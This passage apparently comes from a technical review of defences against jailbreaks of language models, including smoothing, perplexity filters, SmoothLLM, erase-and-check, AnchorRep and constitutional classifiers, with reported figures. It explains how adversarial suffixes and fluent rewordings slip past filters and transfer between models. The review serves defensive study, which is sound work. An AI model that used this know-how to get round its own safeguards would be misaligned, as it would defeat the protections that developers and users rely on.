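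Random masking shows how a vote can support a proof. If each copy of an $n$-word text shows only $k$ random words, the share of copies that show at least one of $d$ changed words is

$$1 - \binom{n-d}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

If each copy shows two of a text's 20 words and the attacker changes two words, 19.5% of all possible copies show a changed word. If the model labels 75% of the copies "positive", the attacker can't reduce that share below 55.5%, so the majority label stays the same. This certificate covers any replacement words, even antonyms, but not insertions or a new word order.

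In practice, the developer estimates the vote from a sample of the copies. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) calculates that with fewer than six copies, a 95% confidence interval can't exclude a tie, even when they all agree. A close vote requires sampling many more copies.

Smoothing can also reduce ordinary accuracy. In *Causal Intervention*'s tests, the accuracy of SAFER, a method that smooths over word substitutions, fell from 96% to 82%. The paper attributes the loss to random substitutions between unrelated words. Its own method certified 76.45% of IMDB reviews and 90.58% of Yelp reviews. At most 23.55% of the IMDB reviews could therefore be misclassified after substitutions within the certified set, including any that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

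### Filters for improbable text

An aligned model has to handle requests of any length and wording, so a list of allowed synonyms is of little use. Many defences instead look for signs of an attack in the prompt. Perplexity is the most common one for adversarial suffixes. For a text of $n$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big).$$

A text has a perplexity of 20 if a language model gives each of its tokens a probability of 1/20. Pratap and colleagues cite an earlier finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

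Averaging perplexity over a whole prompt can hide a short burst of gibberish. If a 20-token request has a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 5,000, the combined prompt has a perplexity of only 316. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) therefore also tested a filter that scores ten tokens at a time. With thresholds set so that no unaltered harmful request triggered them, this filter and the whole-prompt filter both caught every prompt the optimiser produced. But filtering also flagged about one in ten ordinary prompts on average, which would be a serious drawback for a public chatbot.

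Fluent rewording is much harder to catch with a perplexity filter because it consists of words to which a language model assigns high probability. A threshold low enough to flag it would also flag many ordinary users' prompts. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 readable jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tested six defences with open models of 14 to 35 billion parameters. The perplexity filter flagged none of its 3,000 test records.

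That result is less striking than it looks, because the records reuse the same 100 prompts. Pratap and colleagues also define a semantic jailbreak partly by its ordinary perplexity, so a perplexity filter was almost bound to miss it. The test does show that readable jailbreaks of this kind are easy to find in public.

### Comparing several versions of a prompt

Adversarial suffixes also tend to stop working after small changes, according to *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024), a survey of attacks on generative models. SmoothLLM uses this weakness. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each one, and follows the majority of the outcomes. If each copy independently defeats the attack with probability $\alpha$, the defence succeeds with probability

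$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

If each of nine altered copies of a prompt independently blocks the attack with probability $\alpha = 0.8$, a majority vote blocks it 98% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the vote blocks it only 2% of the time, so voting makes the more likely outcome for a single copy even more likely. Pratap and colleagues report that the published success rate of GCG fell below 1% when SmoothLLM changed 10% of the characters. On their readable prompts, character changes increased attack success in at least one case.

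Erase-and-check deletes tokens one by one from the end of a prompt and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If the attacker adds a suffix no longer than the maximum deletion, one version will be the original request alone, so the filter should detect the attack at least as often as it detects plain harmful requests. The two published versions have certified accuracies of 92% and 99%. A reworded request has no separate suffix to remove, and in Pratap and colleagues' test the number of deleted tokens did not affect the success rate.

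Semantic smoothing rewrites the prompt, for example by paraphrasing, summarising or translating it, and then compares the outcomes. This should help against attacks that depend on exact wording, but it is less likely to help against attacks that work through their meaning, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning.

All of these defences take extra computing time. SmoothLLM needs $N$ replies for each prompt, and semantic smoothing also has to generate the rewrites. Erase-and-check needs 21 filter runs to cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts and its errors were independent, 21 runs would wrongly flag 19% of harmless prompts. The real rate would be lower, since the versions are so similar that their errors would overlap. Altering the prompt can also make the answers worse, for example when a summary drops a detail the user needed.

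Pratap and colleagues conclude that, within one type of attack, the choice of model matters more than the choice of defence. This is consistent with the large differences Meade and colleagues found between preference-optimised and fine-tuned models.

### AnchorRep

*AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, September 2026) is a defence based on the idea that attacks transfer because models represent harmful prompts in similar ways. It trains a small set of weights, added to the target model, to make the target's representations of these prompts less like those of another model, the *anchor*, whose weights stay fixed.

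They measure similarity with CKA. For each model, they make a table $K$ of the dot products between its representations of every pair of prompts, after subtracting the averages. Training then reduces

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_2)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_1K_1)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_2K_2)}},$$

which is 1 when the two tables are proportional. Other terms in the training objective move harmful prompts towards refusal and keep the model's behaviour on harmless prompts close to the original. Training uses 30 harmful prompts and no adversarial texts, and takes 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

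Wertheizer and colleagues tested transfer between models using about 2,000 GCG texts from 20 source models. The table gives success rates after manual checks of the judge's verdicts.

| Target | Before AnchorRep | After AnchorRep |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 36.02% | 1.14% |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.87% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.49% | 0.43% |
| Phi-3-medium | 1.34% | 0.00% |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.14% | 0.95% |

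Only Mistral had much room to improve. Texts from each of the other 19 sources had worked on it 23% to 47% of the time, and training reduced all of these rates to 2.5% or less. The small changes on the other models are less certain. On Llama 3, for instance, the rate measured by the automatic judge rose from 2.48% to 2.85% in the same comparison.

Wertheizer and colleagues separately tested transfer between prompts by trying each of 15 suffixes on 29 requests it was not made for, with Mistral as the target. AnchorRep reduced the success rate from 51.3% to 1.8%. The suffixes came from five source models, so many of these attempts also involved transfer between models. The test had no baseline without a suffix, and some requests may have been easy, since four of the five groups of suffixes worked on every misinformation request. On undefended Llama 3 and Vicuna, transfer between prompts was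 already below 1%.

Wertheizer and colleagues suggest that further optimisation fits a suffix too closely to its original prompt, but their evidence is mixed. GCG's loss is high when the surrogate still gives the desired reply a low probability. Less optimised suffixes, with a loss of at least 1.5, worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for the rest. However, the percentages imply that this high-loss group contained only three suffixes, one of which worked on 27 of the 29 requests. When they varied the length of the search, transfer was slightly higher after the longest search (36.2%) than after the shortest (30.0%).

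It is also doubtful that AnchorRep works by making representations less similar. When Wertheizer and colleagues removed the CKA term on Mistral, transfer between models still fell to zero. However, refusals of harmless but sensitive prompts in the OR-Bench benchmark rose by 32.4 percentage points, compared with 4.1 points under the full method. The CKA term therefore seems to matter more for limiting false refusals than for stopping transfer.

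The evidence for AnchorRep's premise, that attacks transfer better between similar models, is also mixed. Within model families, the rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 after one model that lowered it was excluded. Between families, where AnchorRep is meant to help, the correlation was −0.34.

The change in false refusals on OR-Bench varied by model, from a fall of 7.7 points to a rise of 6.2. On another set of harmless prompts, Vicuna's refusal rate rose from 23.6% to 36.4%. An older defence, Circuit Breakers, reduced transfer to Mistral about as much as AnchorRep did, but it turned 22.1% of replies to harmless prompts into gibberish, compared with none for AnchorRep.

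Defences tested only on fixed, transferred texts can look stronger than they are against an attacker who adapts. For example, when attacks were run directly on the defended Mistral model, GCG succeeded 40% of the time, down from 76%, and the readable attack TAP succeeded 58% of the time, the same as before.

### Classifiers for prompts and replies

Separate classifiers can protect a model without changing how it represents a prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a system in which one classifier checks the user's prompt and another checks the reply as the model writes it. The developers generate artificial training examples from a *constitution*, which defines permitted and harmful kinds of content.

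A reworded prompt can fool the input classifier, as it can any text classifier. The output classifier can still catch the attack because it checks the model's reply, which contains any harmful instructions the model wrote, regardless of how the attacker prepared the prompt.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested this system and newer versions at Anthropic. They replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the prompt, since a reply can look harmless out of context. Paid testers tried to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A vulnerability counted as high-risk if it yielded answers to more than five questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

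| System | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 |

The testers kept changing their approach in search of something that worked, so these figures aren't attack success rates. This made it a harder test of the systems than a fixed set of transferred texts would be. The difference between the systems is uncertain because the exchange classifier's rate is based on only two vulnerabilities.

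The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the original pair. The two-stage version is cheaper because a smaller classifier checks all traffic and sends about 10% of it to a larger one. The smaller classifier costs about a third as much per exchange, so the total is roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the cost of using the larger one for everything.

The final version also uses a *linear probe*, which estimates from the model's activations whether an exchange is harmful. The model already computes these activations to write its reply, so the probe adds almost no computation. The full system needs less than a fortieth of the computation of the single exchange classifier.

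False refusals fell as well. The original system refused 38 of every 10,000 exchanges in real traffic, while the final version flagged five. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been real attacks, so the false alarm rate could be even lower.

In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a jailbreak that got the final version to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. The paid testers had found none for the two-stage version either, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. These classifiers all cover a narrow set of subjects. A classifier for everything an aligned model should refuse would have to make many more borderline decisions, and would probably refuse more harmless requests.
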